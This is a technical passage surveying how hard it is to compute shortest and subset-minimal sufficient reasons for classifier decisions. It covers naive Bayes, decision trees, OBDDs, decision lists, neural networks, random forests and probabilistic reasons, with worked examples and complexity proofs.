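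The product for "young" is about 0.00144 and the one for "older" is about 0.00011, so the classifier outputs "young". The importances of the four features are about 6.4, 5.9, 0 and 2.5. Station 3 gets 0 because liking it is already evidence for "older", so changing that feature could only strengthen the decision "young".

The greedy method keeps stations 1 and 2. In the worst case, the listener also likes stations 3 and 4. The products are then 0.000361 for "young" and 0.000344 for "older", so the answer is still "young". Station 1 alone is not sufficient, so this reason is a shortest one. The paper also gives an algorithm that lists all the subset-minimal reasons and takes log-linear time to get from one to the next.

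The earlier method of Shih and colleagues first compiles the naive Bayes classifier into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which can take exponential time and space. Someone who keeps only the diagram also loses the fast algorithm for finding shortest reasons for naive Bayes classifiers. Finding a shortest reason is NP-hard for OBDDs in general, so probably no fast algorithm works for all of them.

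### Adding at AND gates

The swapped rule from the last section adds lengths at AND gates and takes the minimum at OR gates. It failed for decision graphs because the inputs of an AND gate could share features. If the complete reason is a monotone, ∧-decomposable formula, the inputs of an AND gate share no features, so the rule gives the length of a shortest reason. The inputs of an OR gate may still share features, but the rule remains correct because making one input true is enough.

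Whether the rule works depends on how we write the formula. We had two versions of the complete reason for the rejected applicant. The first is ∧-decomposable:

$$(\text{essay} \land \text{interview}) \lor (\text{SAT} \land \text{GPA} \land \text{interview})$$

The rule gives lengths of 2 and 3 for the two AND gates, and the minimum is 2, which is correct. The second version is

$$\text{interview} \land (\text{SAT} \lor \text{essay}) \land (\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay})$$

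Here the rule gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, because the essay occurs in two inputs of the same AND gate.

We can write any complete reason in the first way, by joining all the subset-minimal reasons with OR, but there may be billions of them. The rule is useful only if we can get a compact ∧-decomposable formula. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce one for every decision tree, because we could use it to find shortest reasons for trees in polynomial time, which is NP-hard.

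### Graphs in which better values never hurt

For some classifiers, we get such a formula. In the admissions graph, a better result never turns an admission into a rejection. So to check whether some of the applicant's values are sufficient for rejection, we only need to look at the completion in which every other value is as good as possible. If that applicant is rejected, so is everyone else who shares the values we kept.

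This completion follows a single path through the graph. At each node, it takes the edge for the applicant's own value if we kept the feature, and the edge for the best value if we didn't. We can therefore search for a shortest reason by looking for the cheapest path to rejection. The edge for the best value is free, the edge for the applicant's own value costs 1, and all other edges are closed. There are three open paths:

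| Path to rejection | Features kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAT at least 1450, failed essay, failed interview | essay, interview | 2 |
| SAT below 1450, medium GPA, failed interview | SAT, GPA, interview | 3 |
| SAT below 1450, high GPA, failed essay, failed interview | SAT, essay, interview | 3 |

The first path gives the shortest reason, the second gives the other subset-minimal reason, and the third gives a sufficient set with a redundant feature.

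The same method works for any monotone classifier given as a decision graph with the test-once property. With yes/no features and a yes decision, the worst completion turns every free feature off. We therefore give each "off" edge length 0 and each "on" edge length 1, and remove the "on" edges for features that are off in the instance. Every remaining path from the root to a yes leaf gives a sufficient set, made up of the features whose "on" edges it follows. Conversely, if we take any sufficient set and turn all other features off, the resulting input follows a remaining path to a yes leaf, and the length of this path is at most the size of the set. So a shortest path to a yes leaf gives a shortest reason, and we can find one in a single pass through the graph, starting from the leaves.

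In a monotone decision graph, a shortest reason can be found by computing a minimum-weight path to a leaf of the instance's own class. A shortest contrastive set can be found in any decision graph, monotone or not, by computing a minimum-weight path to a leaf of another class.

This is a case of the rule for AND and OR gates. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the functions that the graph computes below the "off" and "on" edges of a node that tests $x$. In general, the function at the node is

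$$(\neg x \land f_0) \lor (x \land f_1)$$

If the classifier is monotone, $f_1$ is true whenever $f_0$ is, so we can leave out $\neg x$ and write $f_0 \lor (x \land f_1)$. The test-once property ensures that $x$ doesn't occur in $f_1$, so the formula is ∧-decomposable. The rule then gives the smaller of the length of $f_0$ and one plus the length of $f_1$, which is the weight of the minimum-weight path.

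In the earlier tree that tests $x_2, \dots, x_n$ before $x_1$, the instance's own path gives a reason with $n-1$ features. The minimum-weight path takes the weight-0 edge for "off" at $x_2$ and then keeps $x_1$ on, for a total weight of 1.

The method doesn't apply to the hard trees from the earlier proof, because they are not monotone. In the tree for the sets $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, suppose $a$ is on and $b$, $c$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are off. The path through the tree leaves the chain at $s_1$, and the output is yes because $a$ is on. Turning on $s_1$ changes the output to no, because the path then leaves the chain at $s_2$, and $b$ and $c$ are both off.

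### Monotone classifiers that are still hard

A subset-minimal reason can be found in polynomial time for every monotone classifier that runs in polynomial time. Each sufficiency check requires running the classifier on just one input, and we don't need to know how the classifier works inside. This is why Marques-Silva counts monotone classifiers among the tractable families.

For shortest reasons, we do. Consider a classifier that answers yes if every condition on a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of several features to be on:

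$$(a \lor b) \land (b \lor c) \land (a \lor c)$$

When all the features are on, a set of features is sufficient for a monotone formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) exactly when it contains at least one feature from each clause. We can write any list of sets as the clauses of such a formula, so finding a shortest reason is the hitting set problem itself. It follows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can translate every monotone CNF formula into a decision graph with the test-once property.

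The difficulty of finding a shortest reason can also depend on which decision we want to explain. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules and a default answer for inputs that match none of them. Suppose the rules output yes if $a$ and $b$ are on, if $b$ and $c$ are on, or if $a$ and $c$ are on, and the default is no.

The shortest reason for a yes is the shortest rule that applies. If a set of features is sufficient, some rule must still apply when every feature outside the set is off, so the set contains all of that rule's features. When every feature is off and the answer is no, the shortest reason is the smallest set that includes at least one feature from each rule, so finding it is the hitting set problem again. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) use this construction in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* to prove that finding shortest reasons is hard for decision sets.

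### Short reasons

Few people want to read a reason with 30 features. If we only care about reasons with at most $k$ of the $n$ features, we can check every set of up to $k$ features, which takes about $n^k$ checks. With 50 features, there are about 2.1 million sets of five, which a computer can handle, but more than 10 billion sets of ten.

Parameterized complexity theory asks whether we can do better by keeping $k$ out of the exponent of $n$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most

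$$g(k) \cdot n^c$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant and $g$ can be any computable function, even one that grows very fast. Vertex cover, the hitting set problem for sets with two elements, is fixed-parameter tractable, since about $2^k$ times the size of the graph is enough.

For hitting sets in general, such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. Researchers sort parameterized problems into a sequence of classes

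$$\text{FPT} \subseteq \text{W}[1] \subseteq \text{W}[2] \subseteq \dots$$

where FPT contains the fixed-parameter tractable ones. They believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before it. A problem is W[2]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for everything in W[2], and the hitting set problem is W[2]-hard when $k$ is the size of the hitting set.

Our reduction to trees keeps $k$ the same, so finding shortest reasons for trees is W[2]-hard too. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this even for trees that test the features in the same order on every path. They find this surprising because fixing the order is a strong restriction. An earlier version of their work (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) has the same result for OBDDs.

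The hardness comes from contrastive sets with many features. If none of the sets $D_\ell$ has more than $d$ features, we can search as follows:

1. Pick a set $D_\ell$ that the current features don't hit.
2. Try adding each of its features in turn, and continue the search from there.
3. Give up on a branch once it has $k$ features and still misses a set.

Every reason must contain a feature from the set we picked, so one of the branches leads to it. There are at most $d^k$ branches. A decision tree of depth ten has at most ten features on any path, so $d$ is at most 10. If the tree uses 200 features and we want a reason with four, there are at most 10,000 branches, compared with about 65 million sets of four features. Finding a shortest reason is therefore much easier for shallow trees than the general result suggests.

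### Trees with few leaves of one class

A decision tree may have many features but only a few leaves whose class differs from the decision being explained. Let $L$ be the number of these leaves. For example, a bank's tree may approve applicants in only a few situations, and a rejected applicant may ask why. In such cases, we can find a shortest reason by dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem and stores the results.

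Let $H_i$ be the set of leaves that feature $i$ rules out, which are the leaves $\ell$ with $i \in D_\ell$. For any group $A$ of leaves of other classes, let $B_i(A)$ be the smallest number of features we need from the first $i$ to rule out every leaf in $A$. We either leave out feature $i$ or pay 1 for it and no longer have to worry about the leaves in $H_i$:

$$B_i(A) = \min\big(B_{i-1}(A),\; 1 + B_{i-1}(A \setminus H_i)\big)$$

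At the start, $B_0(\emptyset) = 0$ and $B_0(A) = \infty$ for every other group. The length of a shortest reason is $B_n$ of the group of all $L$ leaves, and we can recover the reason by tracing back the choices. There are $2^L$ groups and $n$ features, so this takes about $2^L \cdot n$ steps. With 50 features, that is about 52 million steps for 20 leaves, but about $6 \times 10^{31}$ for 100 leaves, which is too many to run.

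A similar method works if only a few leaves, say $M$, belong to the instance's own class. We guess which of these leaves remain reachable once the reason's features are fixed, and mark the paths to those leaves. If only one branch of a node is marked, it must be the branch the instance takes, and we have to fix that node's feature. We then check whether the fixed features are sufficient. Trying all $2^M$ guesses and keeping the smallest sufficient set gives a shortest reason, because one of the guesses is right.

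For a tree with two classes, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the smaller of these two numbers. They translate the tree into a Boolean circuit and express "this set is sufficient" as a fixed-length formula in a suitable logic. A known theorem then gives an algorithm for every circuit of small rank-width, a measure of how complicated the wiring is. The proof also covers several other models, including small ensembles of trees. For a single tree, the two direct methods are simpler and have much better explicit bounds, because the bound on the rank-width is already exponential in the number of leaves.

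### Narrow OBDDs

For an OBDD, the width is a more useful measure than the number of leaves, because all paths may end in the same two leaves. To compute it, we first add tests where necessary so that every path tests every feature, which takes polynomial time. The width $w$ is then the largest number of nodes that test the same feature.

We go through the features in order and keep track of which nodes are reachable. From each reachable node, we follow only the branch for the instance's value if we fix the next feature, and both branches if we leave it free. For each set of reachable nodes, we store the fewest features we must fix to reach it. At the end, we take the smallest stored number for which only the instance's class is reachable. Each level has at most $2^w$ sets, so this takes about $2^w \cdot n$ steps, apart from a factor of $w$ for updating the sets.

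This helps a lot for the classifier with 20 pairs of features, which answers yes if both features of some pair are on. At any point, we only need to know whether both features of an earlier pair were on and, in the middle of a pair, whether its first feature was on. The width is therefore 3, so there are at most eight sets to consider for each of the 40 features. The method based on leaves doesn't help here, because any tree for this classifier is far too large.

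Marques-Silva is skeptical about the practical value of such algorithms. He writes that decades of work on parameterized algorithms have produced major theoretical advances without matching practical impact, while satisfiability solvers have been successful. I think his warning is fair for the general theorem for circuits. It applies less to the simple methods for shallow trees and narrow diagrams, which need little more than a table or a short recursive search.

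### Rules are harder than trees

Decision sets look even simpler than trees, as do decision lists, in which the rules have an order and the first one that applies determines the answer. Here is a decision list from Ordyniak and colleagues:

1. If $x$ and $y$ are on, answer no.
2. Otherwise, if $x$ and $z$ are off, answer yes.
3. Otherwise, if $y$ is off and $z$ is on, answer no.
4. Otherwise, answer yes.

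If only $z$ is on, the third rule applies and the answer is no. The shortest reason is $\{y, z\}$, the features in that rule. With $y$ off and $z$ on, neither of the first two rules can apply, whatever $x$ is.

In longer lists, it can be hard to work out which rules might apply. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard for decision sets and decision lists, and remains so when every rule has at most three conditions. Suppose every rule in a decision set outputs yes and the default is no. The empty set is then sufficient for a yes exactly when every input matches at least one rule, and deciding this is a standard coNP-complete problem. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only subset-minimal reason, so an algorithm that finds subset-minimal reasons would also solve that problem.

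Looking only for short reasons doesn't help either, because it is already hard to decide whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason. Having few rules does help. Ordyniak and colleagues use the same general theorem about circuits to show that finding a shortest reason is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules.

All of these results assume that we can see inside the model. Ordyniak and coauthors instead study the parameterized complexity of finding explanations from a sample of inputs that a black-box model has classified. Work on reasons that may sometimes fail has led to further structural restrictions on trees, discussed later.

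The table lists the cases covered so far. "Polynomial" for a subset-minimal reason means that the deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time, because each sufficiency check does. "Direct argument" as the source means that the method is one of those described above.

| Classifier or restriction | Subset-minimal reason | Shortest reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | about $n \log n$ | Barceló and colleagues; *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* |
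| Naive Bayes with two classes | polynomial | about $n \log n$ | *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* |
| Monotone, ∧-decomposable complete reason | polynomial | linear in the formula | direct argument |
| Monotone decision graph | polynomial | linear in the graph | direct argument |
| Monotone CNF formula | polynomial | NP-complete, W[2]-hard in $k$ | direct argument |
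| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete, W[2]-hard in $k$ | Barceló and colleagues; Ordyniak and colleagues |
| Decision tree, contrastive sets of at most $d$ features | polynomial | about $d^k$ times the size of the tree | direct argument |
| Decision tree, $L$ leaves of other classes | polynomial | about $2^L \cdot n$ | direct argument |
| OBDD | polynomial | NP-complete, W[2]-hard in $k$ | Ordyniak and colleagues |
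| OBDD of width $w$ | polynomial | about $2^w \cdot n$ | direct argument |
| Decision set or decision list | coNP-hard | coNP-hard even for constant $k$ | Ordyniak and colleagues |
| Decision set or decision list with few rules | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable | Ordyniak and colleagues |

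## How much harder is the problem for neural networks and tree ensembles?

For a decision tree, we can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient, so only choosing the set is hard. For a neural network or a random forest, even checking one set is hard, so finding a shortest reason combines the difficulty of choosing a set with the difficulty of checking it.

### "There is a set such that every completion..."

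Written out, the question whether an instance $x$ has a sufficient set with at most $k$ features is

$$\exists S \text{ with } |S| \le k \;\; \forall y \in \mathrm{Comp}(x, S): \; M(y) = M(x)$$

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the yes/no questions that ask whether some object exists such that a condition holds for every choice of a second object. Both objects must be short, and we must be able to check the condition in polynomial time. NP questions have only the "exists" part, and coNP questions have only the "for every" part.

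For a tree, a search for open paths answers the "for every" part in polynomial time, so only "exists" is left and the question is in NP. For networks, nobody knows such a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues compare three questions:

| Question | Form | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | for every | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the decision? | exists | P | NP-complete |
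| Is there a sufficient set with at most $k$ features? | exists, for every | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For a tree, a small sufficient set is a short proof of a yes answer because it can be checked quickly. This doesn't work for a network, where checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$, which most complexity theorists doubt, no other kind of short, quickly checkable proof works for every network either.

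The "exists" part adds difficulty only if $k$ can grow. If $k$ is fixed at 3, for example, there are only about $n^3$ sets to consider, and one counterexample per set proves that the answer is no. The question is then in coNP, as is checking a single set.

### Networks can imitate circuits

Barceló and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons, networks made of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with 0. The last neuron instead answers yes if its sum, including the constant, is at least 0. A linear classifier is a network with no hidden layers, that is, no layers between the input and the last neuron.

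When the inputs are 0 or 1, single neurons can act as logical gates:

- NOT $x$ is $\mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$.
- The AND of $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + \dots + x_m - (m-1))$.
- We can build OR from NOT and AND.

A neuron can also pass on a 0 or 1 unchanged, which lets us arrange the gates in layers. We can therefore turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time. For example, we can build the classifier "both $x_1$ and $x_2$, or both $x_3$ and $x_4$" from two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_3 + x_4 - 1)$. The output neuron returns 1 if their sum is at least 1.

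Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is therefore hard for the same reason as for decision sets. If we build a network that computes a Boolean formula, the empty set is sufficient for a "yes" exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. As with decision sets, this makes subset-minimal reasons hard to find too.

Shortest contrastive sets also become hard to find. Given a graph, we build a network with one feature per vertex that outputs yes if at least one end of every edge is on. When every feature is off, a smallest set of features we can turn on to get a yes is a smallest vertex cover.

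### From Umans's problem to networks

To prove that shortest reasons are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, Barceló and colleagues start from shortest implicant core, which Christopher Umans proved to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete in 2001. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins terms with OR, and each term joins variables or negated variables with AND. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) defines the problem as finding a shortest implicant $X' \subseteq X$, given a DNF formula $\varphi$ and an implicant $X$ of $\varphi$. The yes/no version is to decide whether some such $X'$ has at most $k$ conditions.

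If $X$ gives every variable a value, then $X$ is an instance and $X'$ is a shortest reason for a yes. But $X$ may leave some variables out, while an instance has to include them all. We can't just give the missing variables arbitrary values, as this formula shows:

$$\varphi = (c \land a_1 \land a_2) \lor (\neg c \land b_1 \land b_2), \qquad X = \{a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2\}$$

The formula depends on the two $a$'s if $c$ is on and on the two $b$'s if $c$ is off. Since $X$ doesn't include $c$, it needs all four variables, so it contains no shorter implicant. To get an instance, we have to choose a value for $c$. If $c$ is on, $\{c, a_1, a_2\}$ is sufficient, and if $c$ is off, $\{c, b_1, b_2\}$ is. Either way, the instance has a reason with three features, so the answer for $k = 3$ changes from no to yes.

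Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making the missing variables too expensive to use. They replace each of them with $k+1$ copies and require the formula to hold for every copy:

$$\varphi' = \varphi^{(1)} \land \varphi^{(2)} \land \dots \land \varphi^{(k+1)}$$

Here $\varphi^{(i)}$ is $\varphi$ with each missing variable replaced by its $i$th copy and the variables in $X$ left unchanged. The instance takes its values from $X$ and has all the copies off. In the example with $k = 3$, a reason that relied on $c$ would have to include all four copies of $c$ as well as $b_1$ and $b_2$, six features in total.

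We now have to show that $X$ contains an implicant of $\varphi$ with at most $k$ conditions exactly when the instance has a sufficient set with at most $k$ features.

Suppose first that $X$ contains such an implicant. It makes every $\varphi^{(i)}$ true, because these formulas differ from $\varphi$ only in the names of the missing variables. It is therefore sufficient for $\varphi'$.

Now suppose a set $S$ of at most $k$ features is sufficient. There are $k+1$ groups of copies, so $S$ has no feature from at least one group, say the $i$th. Since $S$ guarantees $\varphi'$, it guarantees $\varphi^{(i)}$. The copies in other groups don't occur in $\varphi^{(i)}$, so we can drop them from $S$. The remaining features are all in $X$ and guarantee $\varphi^{(i)}$, and therefore also $\varphi$.

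Finally, we turn $\varphi'$ into a network. Although $\varphi'$ is no longer a DNF formula, a network can simulate any circuit. The network has polynomial size because we can assume that $k$ is smaller than the size of $X$, since otherwise $X$ itself is short enough.

### Approximation is much harder too

For trees, the greedy algorithm finds a reason that is longer than the shortest by at most a logarithmic factor. For shortest implicant core, no comparable guarantee is likely. Dick and Umans report that the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard to approximate within a factor of

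$$n^{1-\varepsilon}$$

for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, where $n$ is the total size of the formula and the implicant. This means that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even to tell cases where the shortest implicant has at most $k$ conditions from cases where it has more than $n^{1-\varepsilon} k$. Umans had proved in 1999 that some power of $n$ is out of reach, and later work on dispersers, a type of graph used in the proof, raised the exponent to $1 - \varepsilon$. The factor can hardly get worse, because $X$ itself is at most $n$ times as long as a shortest nonempty implicant.

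The factors in the paper are smaller for related problems. Finding an equivalent DNF formula with as few terms as possible is hard to approximate within a factor of $n^{1/3-\varepsilon}$. If we may only delete terms from the given formula, the factor is $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$.

We can transfer the result for shortest implicant core to networks by making one copy for each condition in $X$, instead of $k+1$ copies. A sufficient set smaller than $X$ then always misses some group of copies, so the shortest reason is exactly as long as the shortest implicant. The copying can roughly square the size of the formula, so the factor for a network with $N$ nonzero weights is about $N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. This grows far faster than the logarithmic factor for trees.

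### What a good solver can do

A neural-network verifier either proves that a network's decision is the same for all inputs in some region or returns a counterexample, so it can check whether a set of features is sufficient. The deletion algorithm, which *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes for classifiers in general, runs this check once per feature. If each check takes a second, the algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason for a network with 50 features in under a minute.

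There is no similar recipe for shortest reasons. Trying every set of five features to find out whether five are enough would take about 2.1 million calls, or about 25 days. A better method may need far fewer calls on a particular network, but no method can always find a shortest reason with polynomially many calls and polynomial time between them unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that longer alternations of "exists" and "for every" add no power beyond some point, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse also rules out approximating the shortest reason within the factor above, even with a perfect solver.

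A solver for Boolean satisfiability has the same limitation. For a tree, we can give the solver a polynomial-size formula that means "there is a sufficient set with at most $k$ features". For a network, the obvious formula is exponentially large because it has a separate condition for every completion. No polynomial-time translation into a single satisfiability problem exists unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$.

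So a fast verifier largely solves the problem of finding a subset-minimal reason, but finding a shortest one still takes a hard search that calls the verifier at each step.

### Random forests

Each tree in a random forest is easy to analyze alone, but the majority vote makes the forest as expressive as a DNF formula. Audemard and colleagues show how to convert a DNF formula with $p$ terms into a forest of $2p-1$ trees. One tree per term outputs yes if that term is true, and the other $p-1$ trees always output yes. The yes votes therefore form a majority exactly when at least one term is true.

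The empty set is therefore sufficient for a yes exactly when the formula is always true, which is why checking a set is coNP-complete for forests. The difficulty depends on the number of trees. With three trees of 100 leaves each, we can go through all million combinations of leaves and check which are possible together, but with 100 such trees there are $10^{200}$ combinations.

Audemard and colleagues credit Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) with proving that recognizing a subset-minimal reason for a forest is DP-complete. A DP question combines an NP question with a coNP question, and both must have the answer yes. The coNP question is whether the set of features is sufficient. The NP question is whether every feature in the set is needed, meaning that some input gets a different decision once we free that feature. We can combine the checks for all the features into one formula, so two calls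 to a satisfiability solver are enough to recognize a subset-minimal reason.

Finding a shortest reason for a forest is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, as it is for networks. Audemard and colleagues derive this from another $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, which is to decide, given clauses that can't all be true together, whether some $k$ or fewer of them also can't all be true together. They add a switch for each clause and build a forest that answers yes if the input violates some clause whose switch is on. In the instance to be explained, all the switches are on. A set of switches is a sufficient reason exactly when the corresponding clauses can't all be true together.

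I think the proof in their 2021 paper has a gap, because a reason may also use the instance's values for the clauses' own variables. Suppose the clauses are "$a$", "not $a$, or $b$" and "not $b$". Any two can be true together, but all three can't. If $a$ is off in the instance, then $a$ and the first clause's switch form a sufficient reason with only two features.

The theorem is still true, and we can prove it with copies again. This time, we replace each variable missing from $X$ by the OR of $k+1$ copies, all of them off in the instance. A reason with at most $k$ features leaves at least one copy of each variable free. That copy can still make the OR true or false, so the reason's features from $X$ must guarantee the original formula on their own. For the earlier example with $k = 3$, we get

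$$(c_1 \land a_1 \land a_2) \lor \dots \lor (c_4 \land a_1 \land a_2) \lor (\neg c_1 \land \neg c_2 \land \neg c_3 \land \neg c_4 \land b_1 \land b_2)$$

This is a DNF formula with five terms, so a forest of nine trees can represent it. In general, the formula stays polynomial in size if every term of the original has a bounded number of conditions. Dick and Umans point out that this is true of the hard cases they use.

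The result extends to boosted trees, which add up numerical scores from many trees instead of counting votes, because a forest is the special case in which every tree contributes $+1$ or $-1$. Bassan and colleagues (2026) also group forests and boosted trees as tree ensembles, and note that hardness results similar to those for networks hold for ensembles.

The DNF formula above can also be written as a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes one term, and the network outputs yes if the sum of the neurons' outputs is at least 1. One hidden layer is therefore enough to make the problem $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. With no hidden layer, the classifier is linear and we can find a shortest reason in about $n \log n$ steps.

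Adding more layers matters only on a finer scale of difficulty. Barceló and colleagues study the shortest contrastive set, with its size $k$ as the parameter, for networks whose weights have few digits. They show that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result assumes that a sequence of classes similar to W[1], W[2] and so on, but defined by circuits of majority gates, keeps growing.

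### Majoritary reasons

Sufficiency is hard to check for a whole forest but easy for each tree, so Audemard and colleagues propose a stricter condition that can be checked one tree at a time. They define a majoritary reason as a set of the instance's feature values that is sufficient for the same decision in more than half of the trees, and that loses this property if we remove any feature.

A majoritary reason is always a sufficient set for the forest, because it fixes the output of a majority of the trees. We can find one by running the deletion algorithm and checking each tree separately, which takes time at most about $n$ times the size of the forest.

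However, a majoritary reason may contain features that aren't needed to guarantee the forest's decision. It has to guarantee that the same majority of trees agrees on every completion, while a sufficient set allows the majority to differ from one completion to another. In one of the paper's examples, a forest of three trees recognizes Cattleya orchids by four features. For a plant with all four, fragrant flowers and a sympodial growth habit are sufficient, but every majoritary reason has three features.

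A majoritary reason can be longer than the shortest reason by as much as we like, even with three small trees. Suppose the first tree answers yes if $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all on, the second answers the opposite, and the third answers yes if $a$ is on. The first two always disagree, so the forest's decision depends only on $a$. When every feature is on, $\{a\}$ is the shortest reason, but the only majoritary reason has all $n+1$ features because it has to fix the answers of both the first and third trees.

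On real data, the loss seems to be smaller. Audemard and colleagues report that majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than the subset-minimal reasons they computed. But the comparison favors majoritary reasons, because the researchers kept the shortest one from 50 random orders for each instance and computed only one subset-minimal reason. We can also find a majoritary reason first, then use a solver to delete any features that aren't needed to guarantee the forest's decision. The solver then has to check only the features in the majoritary reason.

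Finding a shortest majoritary reason is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as finding a shortest reason for a single tree, since a forest may have just one tree. It is in NP because we can check a proposed set tree by tree in polynomial time. The stricter condition removes the "for every" part of the problem, but the reasons may be longer.

### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier stores labeled examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. Suppose the features are binary and distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ.

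Checking a set is easy for this classifier. To see whether some completion is closest to a stored example $q$ of the other class, we only need to try the completion that agrees with $q$ on every free feature. Changing a free feature to match $q$ brings the input one step closer to $q$ and at most one step closer to any other example, so if $q$ was the closest example before the change, it still is. One test per example of the other class is therefore enough, so the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time.

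Finding a shortest reason is NP-hard, by reduction from vertex cover. We give each vertex of a graph a feature and store one positive example with every feature on. For each edge, we store a negative example in which only the features for its two ends are off. If ties go to the positive class, an input is negative exactly when both ends of some edge are off. The sufficient sets for the input with every feature on are therefore the vertex covers of the graph.

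For a triangle with vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$, four stored examples are enough: one with all three features on, and three with exactly one on. Any two features form a shortest reason. Since we can quickly check whether a set is a sufficient reason, the problem is NP-complete, so in this respect the classifier is like a decision tree, not a network. The argument is for one nearest neighbor; if several vote, a completion has to be close to several examples at once, and copying a single one may not be the best choice.

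### Additive models

An additive model computes a score by adding up one function per feature, such as one curve for age and another for income, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. The functions can have any shape. The greedy method for naive Bayes classifiers still finds a shortest reason if we can find the lowest and highest values of each function.

This also covers boosted trees in which every tree tests only one feature, because we can add up the outputs of all the trees that test the same feature. A shortest reason is still easy to find even if the ensemble has thousands of trees.

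If the model may also contain functions of two features, even checking whether a set is sufficient is hard. For any graph, we can build a model whose binary features are the vertices. Each edge subtracts 1 from the score when its two ends have different values, and the model answers yes if the score is at least $-t$. The empty set is sufficient for a yes exactly when no division of the vertices into two groups separates more than $t$ edges. Finding the division that separates the most edges is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. A tree of depth two can compute each edge's contribution, so increasing the depth of boosted trees from one to two is enough to make even subset-minimal reasons hard to find.

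## What changes if a reason may sometimes fail, or must hold for every input?

In Darwiche and Ji's example, failing the interview is not a sufficient reason for rejection, because the classifier admits some applicants who failed. But it rejects 8 of the 12 possible applicants who failed, and someone who wants a short explanation may accept one that holds most of the time.

To make this precise, we keep the instance's values on a set $S$ and draw the other features at random. The set is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with probability at least $\delta$:

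$$\Pr_{y \in \mathrm{Comp}(x,S)}\big[M(y) = M(x)\big] \ge \delta$$

With $\delta = 1$, this is an ordinary sufficient set. For the rejected applicant, the probabilities come from counting:

| Features fixed | Possible applicants who share them | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 10 |
| interview | 12 | 8 |
| SAT, interview | 6 | 5 |
| essay, interview | 6 | 6 |

With $\delta = 0.65$, the interview alone is the shortest reason. With $\delta = 0.8$, we need two features, and the last two rows tie.

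This count treats all possible applicants as equally likely, but in reality some are more common than others. Most of the results below make the same assumption, that the features are independent and each takes all its values with equal probability.

### Adding a feature can make a reason worse

If we add features to a sufficient set, it stays sufficient. The deletion algorithm depends on this, and it is no longer true when $\delta$ is below 1. Take a classifier with four yes/no features that works as follows:

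- If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, it answers yes if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is on.
- If both are off, it always answers yes.
- Otherwise, it answers yes if $x_3$ is on.

When every feature is on, the answer is yes. Here is how likely it is to stay yes:

| Features fixed | Probability of a yes |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6875 |
| $x_1$ | 0.625 |
| $x_2$ | 0.625 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.75 |

Fixing $x_1$ alone lowers the probability because it rules out the case in which both features are off and the answer is always yes.

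Now let $\delta = 0.65$. If the deletion algorithm first removes $x_3$ and $x_4$, it stops at $\{x_1, x_2\}$, since removing either feature alone lowers the probability to 0.625. But removing both gives 0.6875, so the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason and the only subset-minimal one.

A single pass can also stop at a set from which we could still delete a feature. Suppose we try deleting the features in the order $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$. We delete $x_3$ and $x_1$, which leaves $\{x_2, x_4\}$ with probability 0.75. We have to keep $x_4$, because $x_2$ alone gives only 0.625. Then we delete $x_2$, since $x_4$ alone gives 0.75. The pass ends with $\{x_4\}$, although we could now delete $x_4$ too.

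Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a δ-sufficient reason locally minimal if no single feature can be dropped from it. This is the same as being subset-minimal when $\delta = 1$, but weaker when $\delta < 1$, as $\{x_1, x_2\}$ shows. Their printed algorithm makes only one pass, so the reason it returns may not even be locally minimal, as in the example with $x_4$. Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this and takes at most about $n$ times as long.

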